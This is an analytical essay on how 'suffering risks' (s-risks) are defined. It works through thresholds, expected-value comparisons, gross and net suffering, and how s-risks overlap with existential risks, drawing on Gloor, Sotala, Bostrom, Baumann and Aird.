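Suppose action-relevant suffering could come from only two independent scenarios. Scenario A has a probability of 10% and would bring 1,000,000 units of suffering. Scenario B has a probability of 1% and would bring 1,000 units. The expected suffering is then

T = 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 100,010 units.

Scenario B passes the absolute threshold, since it would involve a thousand times as much suffering as Earth's entire history. But that is only about 1% of T, so it fails the relative threshold.

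Now suppose engineers find a safeguard that reduces the probability of A to one in a million. A then contributes 1 unit to expected suffering and B still contributes 10, so T falls to 11. B is now about 91 times as large as T and passes easily, even though it would have the same victims, suffering just as much, and is no more likely than before.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's announcement pointed out the same effect in the other direction. If people become more confident that one terrible event will happen, an unrelated event may stop being an s-risk. The commenter guessed that some people would find this unintuitive, but thought it depended on one's perspective.

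This definition is reasonable if the purpose of the term is to set priorities. While A has a probability of 10%, it accounts for almost all the expected suffering, so people should probably worry about it first. Once A is nearly impossible, B is the main problem left. But the definition is a poor way to measure progress, because the safeguard that removed about 99.99% of the expected suffering also made B an s-risk.

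The relative threshold doesn't reliably exclude the headaches either. They came to 1,000 units, the same as B. If the utopia has a probability of 1%, its headaches aren't an s-risk while A is likely, but they become one when A is almost ruled out. This fits the aim of identifying priorities for people focused on suffering, because headaches would then be most of the suffering left to prevent. But it conflicts with the aim of avoiding the impression that utopia is an s-risk.

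### Size or expected contribution

So far, we have compared the size of each event with T. But T is an average weighted by probability, so one could instead compare it with the event's expected contribution, which is its probability multiplied by its size. On this reading, an event passes if

p × S ≥ c × T.

For scenario B, this means comparing 10 units with T rather than 1,000. The table shows both comparisons.

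| | A has a probability of 10% | A has a probability of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering, T | 100,010 | 11 |
| Size of A compared with T | about 10 times | about 91,000 times |
| Expected contribution of A | 99.99% of T | 9% of T |
| Size of B compared with T | about 1% | about 91 times |
| Expected contribution of B | 0.01% of T | 91% of T |

With c at 10%, both comparisons exclude B before the safeguard and include it afterwards. They give different results for A after the safeguard, because A is still enormous but contributes only 1 of the 11 expected units, or about 9%. They can also give different results for B. If A had a probability of 0.1%, T would be 1,010 units. B's size would be 99% of T, but its expected contribution would be only 1%.

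Comparing expected contributions is always the stricter test, because an event's probability can't exceed 1 and so its expected contribution can't exceed its size.

The phrase "events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts" naturally refers to how much suffering the events would cause if they happened. But Gloor writes that the definition concerns the expected scope of suffering, which he describes as probability times severity or magnitude. This suggests that what matters is how much an event contributes to expected suffering. That reading also fits his purpose better, since an event that accounts for 9% of expected suffering isn't an obvious top priority, however bad it would be.

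Gloor was less definite when a reader asked about likelihood. The reader pointed out that someone might think s-risks were tractable but so unlikely that animal suffering today should come first, and asked him to confirm that the definition made no claim about how likely they were. Gloor replied that this was probably the best way to think of it, though one could argue that the definition takes probabilities into account implicitly, because one has to compare different sources of expected suffering. He didn't think the definition was rigorous enough to survive much scrutiny, but still found it useful as a pointer.

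If contribution is the criterion, whether B is an s-risk depends partly on its probability. Suppose A has a probability of 0.1%, and the probability of B rises from 1% to 50%. The expected contribution of B rises from 10 to 500 units, and T rises from 1,010 to 1,500. B now contributes a third of T instead of 1%, so it has become an s-risk even though the suffering it would cause is unchanged. If size is the criterion, a higher probability counts against B being an s-risk. The size of B falls from 99% to 67% of T, because expected suffering rises as B becomes more likely.

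Probability therefore matters even in a definition that describes s-risks as events. The s-risk could still be the event itself, even if the event qualifies partly because of its probability. Similarly, the favourite in a horse race is a horse, although the odds determine which one.

### Events that are almost certain

The same commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's announcement considered an event that would cause tremendous suffering and was almost certain to happen. Suppose the event would cause 1,000,000 units of suffering and has a one in a billion chance of not happening, and everything else adds 1,000 units to expected suffering. Total expected suffering, T, is then about 1,001,000 units. If the event happened, expected suffering would rise by only 0.001 units, because T already included almost all of the event's suffering. A definition that required a large rise in expected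 suffering would exclude this event, although the commenter thought it was intuitively an s-risk.

One solution is to compare the future with the event to the future without it. The difference is 1,000,000 units, which is nearly all of T. This amounts to comparing the event's size with T.

The commenter also suggested comparing this difference with the suffering expected from other causes, which is only 1,000 units here. This may be closer to what people have in mind, and the event's own probability no longer affects the result, though the probabilities of other events still do. For example, one would compare the 1,000 units of B with the 100,000 expected from A before the safeguard, and with just 1 unit afterwards.

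### When the suffering has many causes

If one compares contributions, whether a risk counts as an s-risk can depend on how finely it is divided. Before the safeguard, A contributes nearly all the expected suffering. Suppose someone divides A into twenty mutually exclusive variants, each with a probability of 0.5%. Each variant contributes 5,000 units, or about 5% of T, so none of them is an s-risk if c is 10%, even though the total expected suffering is unchanged. If one compares sizes instead, every variant still brings 1,000,000 units and qualifies.

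DiGiovanni assumes that large fractions of expected suffering come from relatively few factors that people today can influence, which partly addresses this problem. He thinks the case for focusing on the worst outcomes depends on this assumption, because otherwise one wouldn't expect to find single events responsible for cosmically significant suffering. He compares this to mental illness. If most cases have no common root cause, someone who wants to improve mental health may have to choose among treatments for many different illnesses.

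If the twenty variants shared a cause, such as a civilisation's indifference to the minds it simulates, one could treat them as a single s-risk. But if a thousand unrelated causes each contributed 0.1% of T, none would be an s-risk by the contribution test, however large T was, even though there would still be plenty of suffering to reduce.

### Intensity, number and consent

Each of these calculations treats suffering as a single number, but the definitions don't specify how to calculate it when some beings suffer more intensely than others. The simplest method is to multiply intensity by duration for each being and add up the results. A million beings suffering at an intensity of 1,000 would then count the same as a billion beings suffering at an intensity of 1 for the same length of time.

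Many people would reject this because they think no number of headaches could be as bad as torture. DiGiovanni describes views on which preventing certain forms of suffering always takes priority over other goals. Someone who holds such a view might count only suffering above a certain intensity, and then the billion mild sufferers would add nothing to the total.

Daniel treats intensity and number separately in his talk *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks*. He describes s-risks as involving things like intense involuntary suffering and as affecting a significant part of the universe. If an s-risk must be both severe and widespread, neither the *Black Mirror* story, in which one woman suffers intensely, nor the galaxy-wide utopia with mild headaches qualifies. Unlike the relative threshold, this requirement excludes the headaches however unlikely scenario A is.

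Sotala and Gloor's definition requires "severe suffering", while Althaus and Gloor's current one mentions only the amount. This difference affects whether every s-risk is also a "hyperexistential risk", the LessWrong page's term for the risk of fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. The page's example of an s-risk changed from mildly unhappy experiences to severe suffering. Under the older example, not all s-risks were hyperexistential, because mild unhappiness is very likely not a fate worse than death, but under the newer one, arguably all of them are.

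It is also unclear whether suffering that people choose should count. Daniel and DiGiovanni both refer to involuntary suffering, but DiGiovanni says in a footnote that this isn't essential to the definition. He focuses on it because fewer people would dispute that all involuntary suffering is bad, and because the arguments for prioritising s-risks don't depend on whether voluntary suffering is included. This is a sensible way to avoid a dispute, but it leaves some cases undecided. Suppose a future civilisation had 120 units of suffering, 40 of them from painful challenges that people freely took on. It would pass the absolute threshold of 100 units only if voluntary suffering counted.

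### Past and present suffering

Factory farming is the most obvious candidate for an s-risk that has already happened. DiGiovanni thinks its rise plausibly caused a large fraction of all suffering in Earth's history. He cites an increase in land animals killed for meat from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. If the increase was steady, roughly 2 trillion animals were killed over those fifty years. Yet he calls catastrophes on the scale of s-risks unprecedented.

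The absolute threshold gives the same result. Factory farming is part of the suffering on Earth so far, so it can't exceed the whole. Even if it accounted for 90% of that suffering, it would come to only 0.9 units. It would then be nine times as large as the suffering from all other causes, still well short of a hundred times.

The relative threshold excludes past suffering for a different reason, which is that nobody can influence it any more. Suppose, however, that future factory farming is certain to cause 0.5 units of suffering, and everything else adds another 0.5 units in expectation. Factory farming would then account for half of T and pass the relative threshold by either comparison. It would still fail Gloor's requirement of more suffering than has existed on Earth so far, unless people took it to other planets and it grew enormously.

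Suffering that already exists on other planets could be large enough to count as an s-risk. DiGiovanni points out that the Milky Way may contain billions of planets capable of sustaining life, and that sentient beings may live on them even though we see no alien civilisations. If a billion of these planets had histories like Earth's, they would have contained a billion times as much suffering as Earth has so far. People might call this an s-risk because they don't know whether these beings exist, even though the beings may have been suffering for millions of years. The suffering that future visitors could prevent would count as action-relevant.

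### The name and the smaller cases

Leighton, a contributor to the EA Forum, wrote in a question about terminology that most people can work out roughly what an existential risk is from the word "existential", but "suffering risk" could refer to any amount of suffering. Someone writing about a meteor can call it a catastrophic risk if it threatens widespread destruction and an existential risk if it threatens extinction. Leighton couldn't find a similar pair of terms for risks like the factory farming of aliens, which might cause suffering that is worth considering even though its amount is unknown.

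A respondent who had worked on reducing s-risks admitted to having no perfectly clear definition of them. The respondent used the term for suffering that is both astronomical in scale and enough to make the future bad on balance. There was no standard term for significant suffering that falls short of this, and the respondent suggested "catastrophic suffering risk". Leighton found the suggestion odd because a "catastrophic suffering risk" sounds worse than a "suffering risk" but would be less bad.

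The respondent didn't think the boundary of s-risks mattered much. The line between existential and merely catastrophic risks is important because humanity can recover from a merely catastrophic event but not from an existential one. The boundary of s-risks marks no comparable difference, so people should treat a case just below it like one just above it. This helped Leighton, who had been wasting time trying to decide whether something was an s-risk instead of writing about it.

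The respondent is right about how much the suffering matters, but a sharp boundary can still distort a calculation, as it did when halving a scenario's severity seemed to remove the s-risk entirely.

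## Whether happiness elsewhere counts, and how s-risks relate to existential risks

A threshold for the amount of suffering leaves open whether happiness elsewhere can make up for it. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor give an example with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. They call it an s-risk but not an existential risk, even though there would be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. At that rate, the example would amount to ten billion stars with happy minds around them and one with miserable minds.

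Althaus and Gloor evidently count the suffering without subtracting any happiness. If they subtracted it, this future would count as extremely good. This choice also affects whether every s-risk is an existential risk, because happiness elsewhere is the main reason a future with vast suffering might still fulfil humanity's potential.

### Gross and net suffering

Sotala and Gloor describe a simple way to weigh happiness against suffering, in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. Althaus and Gloor's example has 10³⁵ happy lives and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, so the total is 10³⁵ − 10²⁵, or almost exactly 10³⁵. If unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, the total is negative, and by this measure it would have been better if nobody had existed.

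The respondent who answered Leighton on the EA Forum counts vast suffering as an s-risk only if it makes the future bad on balance. Under this definition, factory farming of aliens would qualify if the aliens' suffering outweighed the good in other beings' lives. Leighton asked whether such a future would be so awful that human extinction would be preferable. The respondent said yes, and thought this was a natural place to draw the line.

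The best argument for the net criterion is that it bears on whether to want humanity to survive. People have reason to want survival if the future would be good on balance, even with its victims, but would do better to hope for an empty universe if it would be bad on balance. The net criterion also makes s-risks worse than extinction by definition, at least if extinction leaves nobody behind to suffer. And nobody would have to call a future with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one a catastrophe.

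The best argument for the gross criterion is that happiness elsewhere doesn't help the victims. Suppose the farmed aliens experience 100 units of suffering while humans enjoy 150 units of happiness. There is no s-risk on the net criterion. If a plague then halves the human population and its happiness falls to 75 units, the alien farms become an s-risk, although nothing about them has changed. Some moral views don't allow subtracting happiness from suffering at all. If a being has a right not to be tortured, for example, other people's happiness doesn't make the torture any less of a violation.

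The net criterion also requires an exchange rate, which Althaus and Gloor define as how much happiness can counterbalance a given amount of suffering. People who agree on every fact about a future may disagree about this rate, and so about whether the future contains an s-risk. The table shows how several futures fare if one happy life balances one unhappy life, and the exchange rate, in happy lives per unhappy life, at which each future would be neither good nor bad. It assumes that any suffering in these futures is large enough to count as vast.

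| Future | Gross criterion | Net criterion, one to one | Rate at which the future breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones | s-risk | no s-risk | 10 billion |
| One galaxy in pain and 500 happy ones | s-risk | no s-risk | 500 |
| A quarter of the universe suffering, the rest happy | s-risk | no s-risk | 3 |
| Three quarters suffering, the rest happy | s-risk | s-risk | one third |
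| Nobody exists | no s-risk | no s-risk | none |

The galaxies example comes from the Future of Life Institute's interview with Kaj Sotala, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018). He says that this future isn't worse than extinction under some value systems, but that its suffering is probably worth avoiding under all of them. Someone who thinks a single life in terrible pain outweighs 1,000 happy ones would consider this future bad on balance. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would say the same of Althaus and Gloor's example, if the unhappy beings suffer that intensely. For that person, the gross and net criteria give the same answers about torture.

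A net count also depends on the period it covers. Sotala and Gloor call it a "net suffering outcome" if unhappy people outnumber happy ones at some point in time, and a "pan-generational net suffering outcome" if they do so among everyone who will ever live. A century with 10 billion unhappy people and 2 billion happy ones is a net suffering outcome, but not a pan-generational one if 500 billion happy people live later. Their third type, an "astronomical suffering outcome", does not subtract happiness from suffering. It requires only that a fraction of the population, at some time, suffers more than everyone in Earth's history.

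An outcome can be pan-generational without being a net outcome at any point if unhappy lives are shorter. Suppose a world always has ten happy inhabitants who live for 100 years each and five unhappy ones who live for ten. At any moment, the happy outnumber the unhappy by two to one, but over 1,000 years there are 100 happy lives and 500 unhappy ones. The same could happen wherever long-lived people keep short-lived animals in bad conditions. The example also shows that neither net type requires vast suffering, which is why the respondent on the EA Forum needs a separate condition about scale.

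The net criterion works better as a test of whole futures than of events, which is a further difficulty if s-risks are events. Suppose the future contains 10 units of happiness, and two unrelated events could each add 6 units of suffering. If only one happens, the future has a value of +4, but if both happen, its value is −2. Neither event makes the future bad without the other, so we can't use the net criterion to say which of them is the s-risk.

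None of the published definitions compared earlier mentions happiness, so they all fit the gross criterion better. Whether a future would be worse than an empty universe is an important question, but people can ask it without making the answer part of the definition of "s-risk".

### Bostrom's grid

The claim that s-risks are worse than extinction usually comes with a diagram. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom arranged risks in a grid by scope, which is how many people they affect, and intensity, which is how badly they affect each person. He used three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of intensity (endurable and terminal). Existential risks occupied the worst corner, global and terminal. Sotala and Gloor added a "hellish" column for fates worse than death, although their chart leaves out the local row. The two charts together look like this:

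| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | extinction | global hellscape |
| Local | recession in a country | genocide | no example given |
| Personal | stolen car | death | extended torture followed by death |

Bostrom had partly anticipated the column in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he wrote "hellish" in brackets at the end of one axis and "cosmic" at the end of the other but explored neither possibility. In a note, he explains that, on some theories of value, certain states, such as having a horrible incurable disease, are much worse than death. A cosmic risk would destroy humanity's future and the potential for intelligent or self-aware beings to arise in the part of the universe we could affect.

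Sotala and Gloor think hellish outcomes deserve more attention. As evidence that some fates are worse than death, they cite a study in which most hospital patients with severe illnesses rated being unable to get out of bed, or needing a feeding tube to live, as worse than dying. They acknowledge that these patients were judging the conditions in advance rather than from experience. But some people with serious illnesses choose euthanasia where the law allows it. Sotala and Gloor argue by analogy that a civilisation could also face something worse than its own death.

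Hellish outcomes may not fall outside Bostrom's "terminal" category. His 2002 examples of terminal outcomes include lifelong imprisonment and permanent enslavement as well as death, so a lifetime of torture would presumably qualify too. In 2013 he replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which covers death and any permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. He also defined existential risks as those that are at least crushing and at least "pan-generational", meaning that they affect all or almost all future generations. A hellish risk of that scope is therefore already an existential risk in Bostrom's scheme, and Sotala and Gloor's extra column only separates the worst existential risks from the others.

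Many s-risks wouldn't be in that corner, however, because scope depends on the share of the population affected. In a civilisation of 10³⁵ beings, 10²⁵ miserable ones around a single star would be a local problem, in the same row as a genocide, even though they would number about a hundred trillion times as many as all the humans who have ever lived. The grid is therefore a poor guide to s-risks if the gross amount of suffering is what matters.

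The names of the levels can also be misleading. In its introduction to the interview, the Future of Life Institute asks what a risk "transgenerational in scope and hellish in severity" would be like. This matches the wording of the 2008 grid that Torres revised, where that scope was wide enough for an existential risk. But in Bostrom's 2013 version, "trans-generational" means affecting humanity for numerous generations, which isn't enough for an existential risk. A tyranny that tortured everyone for ten generations and then collapsed would be trans-generational and hellish, but humanity could still have a long and happy future.

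### Whether s-risks are a kind of existential risk

Daniel introduces s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. He says he will define them as having the largest possible scope and severity, which would put them at the far corner of the grid. But his actual definition requires only severe suffering on a cosmic scale. Misery around one star could meet that definition with a scope far smaller than the largest possible.

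In a passage updated in June 2019, Daniel qualifies the claim. He imagines a quarter of the universe full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might regard this as humanity reaching its full potential, which would make it an s-risk but not an existential risk. Daniel adds that all plausible moral views seem to agree that preventing this suffering would be valuable, though they may disagree about how important it is.

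Baumann gives two answers in his FAQ, depending on what "potential" means in Bostrom's definition. On one view, humanity can reach its potential despite astronomical suffering, and some of the suffering might even be useful to it. His example is "suffering subroutines", parts of larger computer programs that can suffer while they do their work. On this view, s-risks and existential risks overlap, and Baumann gives an example of each combination:

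| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | uncontrolled AI | empty universe |
| **Not an existential risk** | suffering subroutines | utopian future |

On the other view, a future in space is valuable only if it contains no severe suffering. If "potential" means the potential for that kind of future, every s-risk is an existential risk by definition. The cell that held the suffering subroutines would then be empty, because they would move up to the cell with uncontrolled AI.

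The table on the LessWrong page looks similar but answers a different question. It divides existential risks by whether they involve suffering and whether they involve extinction:

| | Extinction | No extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Suffering risk** | An AI wipes out humans and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | An AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
| **Not a suffering risk** | An AI wipes out humans | An AI keeps humans as "pets", limiting their growth without causing immense suffering |

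The advantage of this table is that one can usually tell whether humans are extinct without first deciding what humanity's potential is. But all four of its cases are meant to be existential risks, so it leaves out Baumann's scenario of suffering subroutines in an otherwise flourishing civilisation. An earlier version of the page said only that "many s-risks" can be considered existential risks, which allows for that scenario. The current version calls s-risks an example of existential risk without that qualification.

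Some people use "existential risk" to mean only the risk of extinction. In that sense, s-risks are clearly not a subclass of existential risks, because an AI could fill the universe with suffering while keeping humans alive. Althaus and Gloor quote a 2016 mission statement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge that referred to "human extinction-level risks", and Daniel says he has seen the same usage. Work on preventing extinction doesn't necessarily address s-risks, but someone who hears that s-risks are existential risks may assume it does. Daniel points out that disaster shelters, for example, may make extinction less likely but, to a first approximation, don't change what the future is like if humanity survives.

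### Testing the claims with Aird's diagrams

In one of Aird's Venn diagrams, the circles for existential, suffering and global catastrophes partly overlap. Global catastrophes do serious damage to human well-being around the world. Following Bostrom and Ćirković's book, Aird counts a disaster that kills 10 million people as a global catastrophe, but not one that kills 10,000. Suffering catastrophes may not be global catastrophes if their victims are animals or digital minds, or if people suffer for generations without a sudden rise in deaths. Aird says it is a mistake to treat s-risks as either entirely separate from existential risks or a subset of them.

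One of Aird's examples of an existential catastrophe is people deciding to lock in vast nonhuman suffering. A reader asked why this counts, since humanity survives. Aird answered that destroying humanity's potential essentially means ruling out anything close to the best possible future, and that a future with vast nonhuman suffering is probably not close to it. He acknowledged that even the best future might conceivably contain such suffering, partly because "vast" and "suffering" are both vague.

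A rough calculation shows how close some of these futures are to the best one. Suppose the best future contains only happy beings, and the alternative has the same number of beings but a share s of them are unhappy. Let r be the number of happy lives needed to balance one unhappy life. If the best future has a value of 1, the alternative has a value of

(1 − s) − r × s = 1 − s × (1 + r),

so the share of value lost is s × (1 + r). In Althaus and Gloor's example, s is about one in ten billion. If r is 1, the loss is about one part in five billion, and the future keeps 99.99999998% of the possible value. They mention this loss themselves in a footnote, where they say that the event could be an existential risk only in the rather weak sense that the unhappy beings could have been happy too. By Aird's standard, this is a suffering catastrophe outside the existential circle.

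Daniel's universe, a quarter of which is full of suffering, is harder to classify. With r equal to 1, it loses 0.25 × 2 = 50% of the possible value. If we measure Greaves's two suggested thresholds against the best possible future, Daniel's universe barely counts as an existential catastrophe at 50% and falls well short at 90%. But Greaves measures the loss against what people could have expected before the catastrophe. If they expected a future only half as good as the best one, reaching Daniel's universe would be no loss.

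With r equal to 3, the same universe loses all of the possible value, and with any higher r its value is negative. More generally, a future that is bad on balance loses more than 100% of the possible value. This partly supports the claim that s-risks are a subclass of existential risks. If "s-risk" covered only suffering that makes the future's value negative, nearly every s-risk would also be an existential risk, provided that a good future had been possible. On the gross criterion, the claim fails because an s-risk can involve losing almost none of the best future's value.

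The word "nearly" is needed because some catastrophes are temporary. The torture in Greaves's case of the sadist could outweigh all the happiness that follows, which would make it an s-risk on the net criterion. It would not be an existential catastrophe, because it leaves humanity's potential intact.

### Comparing events with events

These comparisons work because the circles contain events or futures, each of which may involve vast suffering, destroy humanity's potential, or both. Calling s-risks a "subclass" of existential risks makes sense if the terms refer to events, but not if they refer to probabilities. For example, a 5% chance of a suffering catastrophe need not be part of a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe.

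Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20%, the chance of a catastrophe involving vast suffering is 5%, and the chance of a single catastrophe that is both is 4%. That leaves 16% for existential catastrophes without vast suffering, 1% for suffering catastrophes that leave humanity's potential intact, and 79% for neither. If these four possibilities exclude one another, the chance of at least one kind of catastrophe is 21%. Someone who treats the two kinds as entirely separate would add 20% and 5% to get 25%, while someone who thinks every suffering catastrophe is existential would say 20%.

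The difference also matters for policy. Suppose shelters prevent half of the 16%, and all of those cases would have been extinctions. Existential risk falls from 20% to 12%. But 1 in 80 of the futures in which humanity's potential survives contains a suffering catastrophe. If the same is true of the futures that the shelters make possible, the chance of a suffering catastrophe rises from 5% to 5.1%. People who are told that s-risks are existential risks might expect both numbers to fall.

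Comparing a source of danger with an outcome causes a different mistake. Suppose a project to build a very capable AI system has a 10% chance of leaving the universe empty and a 1% chance of producing suffering subroutines in a civilisation that otherwise flourishes. If a risk is a source of danger, the project is both an existential risk and an s-risk, because it could lead to either kind of catastrophe. But none of its possible outcomes is both kinds at once, so the project is not a reason to draw overlapping circles in a diagram of outcomes.

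Baumann writes that some possible futures are "both an x-risk and an s-risk", and his table is clear if one reads both terms as names for catastrophes rather than for the chance of them. Aird gives the catastrophes their own names, distinguishing existential catastrophes from existential risks and using "suffering catastrophe" for the outcome of an s-risk. Whether a catastrophe belongs to both categories can still depend on where one decides the event ends. If an AI wipes out humanity in 2200 and starts simulating suffering minds in 2300, Aird would count the extinction as both because it results in vast suffering. Someone who treated the extinction and the simulations as separate events would count one existential catastrophe and one suffering catastrophe.

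### How moral views change the overlap

Classical utilitarians judge a future by its total happiness minus its total suffering, and give extreme suffering and extreme happiness equal weight (r = 1). If an existential catastrophe must lose 90% of the value of the best future, a suffering catastrophe counts as existential only if at least 45% of the beings are unhappy. Many suffering catastrophes could then fall short of being existential, including some in which a third of all minds are miserable. Sotala says in the Future of Life Institute interview that if only a small fraction of the population suffers, the result may be more comparable to a catastrophic risk than to an existential one.

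Sotala and Gloor conclude that classical utilitarians would want to avoid astronomical and net suffering outcomes but might accept them if that made even more happiness possible. For example, they could accept a period with more misery than happiness if enough happy lives followed. The only outcome they would reject under all circumstances is a pan-generational net suffering outcome, because its total already includes everyone who will ever live, so no later happiness could outweigh the suffering.

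On a suffering-focused view, r is higher. If one unhappy life outweighs 1,000 happy ones, a future loses 90% of its possible value when about one being in 1,100 is unhappy. Nearly all the usual examples of s-risks would then be existential catastrophes, but Althaus and Gloor's would not, because that future would still lose only about a ten-millionth of its possible value. It would count as an existential catastrophe only if r were in the billions, or if happiness couldn't make up for this kind of suffering at all. Aird notes that on a sufficiently suffering-focused view, anything short of almost eliminating suffering might be an existential catastrophe. The suffering circle would then lie entirely inside the existential one, as in Baumann's second answer.

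Such a view also changes how bad an existential catastrophe seems. Sotala and Gloor describe the intuition that making existing people happy is more important than creating new happy people. Someone who shares it may regret the deaths involved in extinction but not the empty universe afterwards. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that if it really were better not to exist, voluntary human extinction shouldn't count as an existential disaster. By 2013, he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if it is relatively benign on some theories of value. Under the later definition, a person can consistently call an empty universe an existential catastrophe and still prefer it to a universe full of suffering.

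Extinction therefore counts as an existential catastrophe whatever one's values, while the classification of futures in which humanity survives may depend on those values. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom calls a future a "flawed realisation" if humanity develops advanced technology but permanently fails to achieve more than a small part of the value it could have achieved. He says that classifying a future this way requires a value judgement. In a note, he applies the idea to animals suffering in nature, possibly including animals on other planets. If helping them is an important value, a civilisation that becomes able to help and never does so could be a flawed realisation. Its failure would then be an existential catastrophe, even if it had caused none of the animals' suffering.
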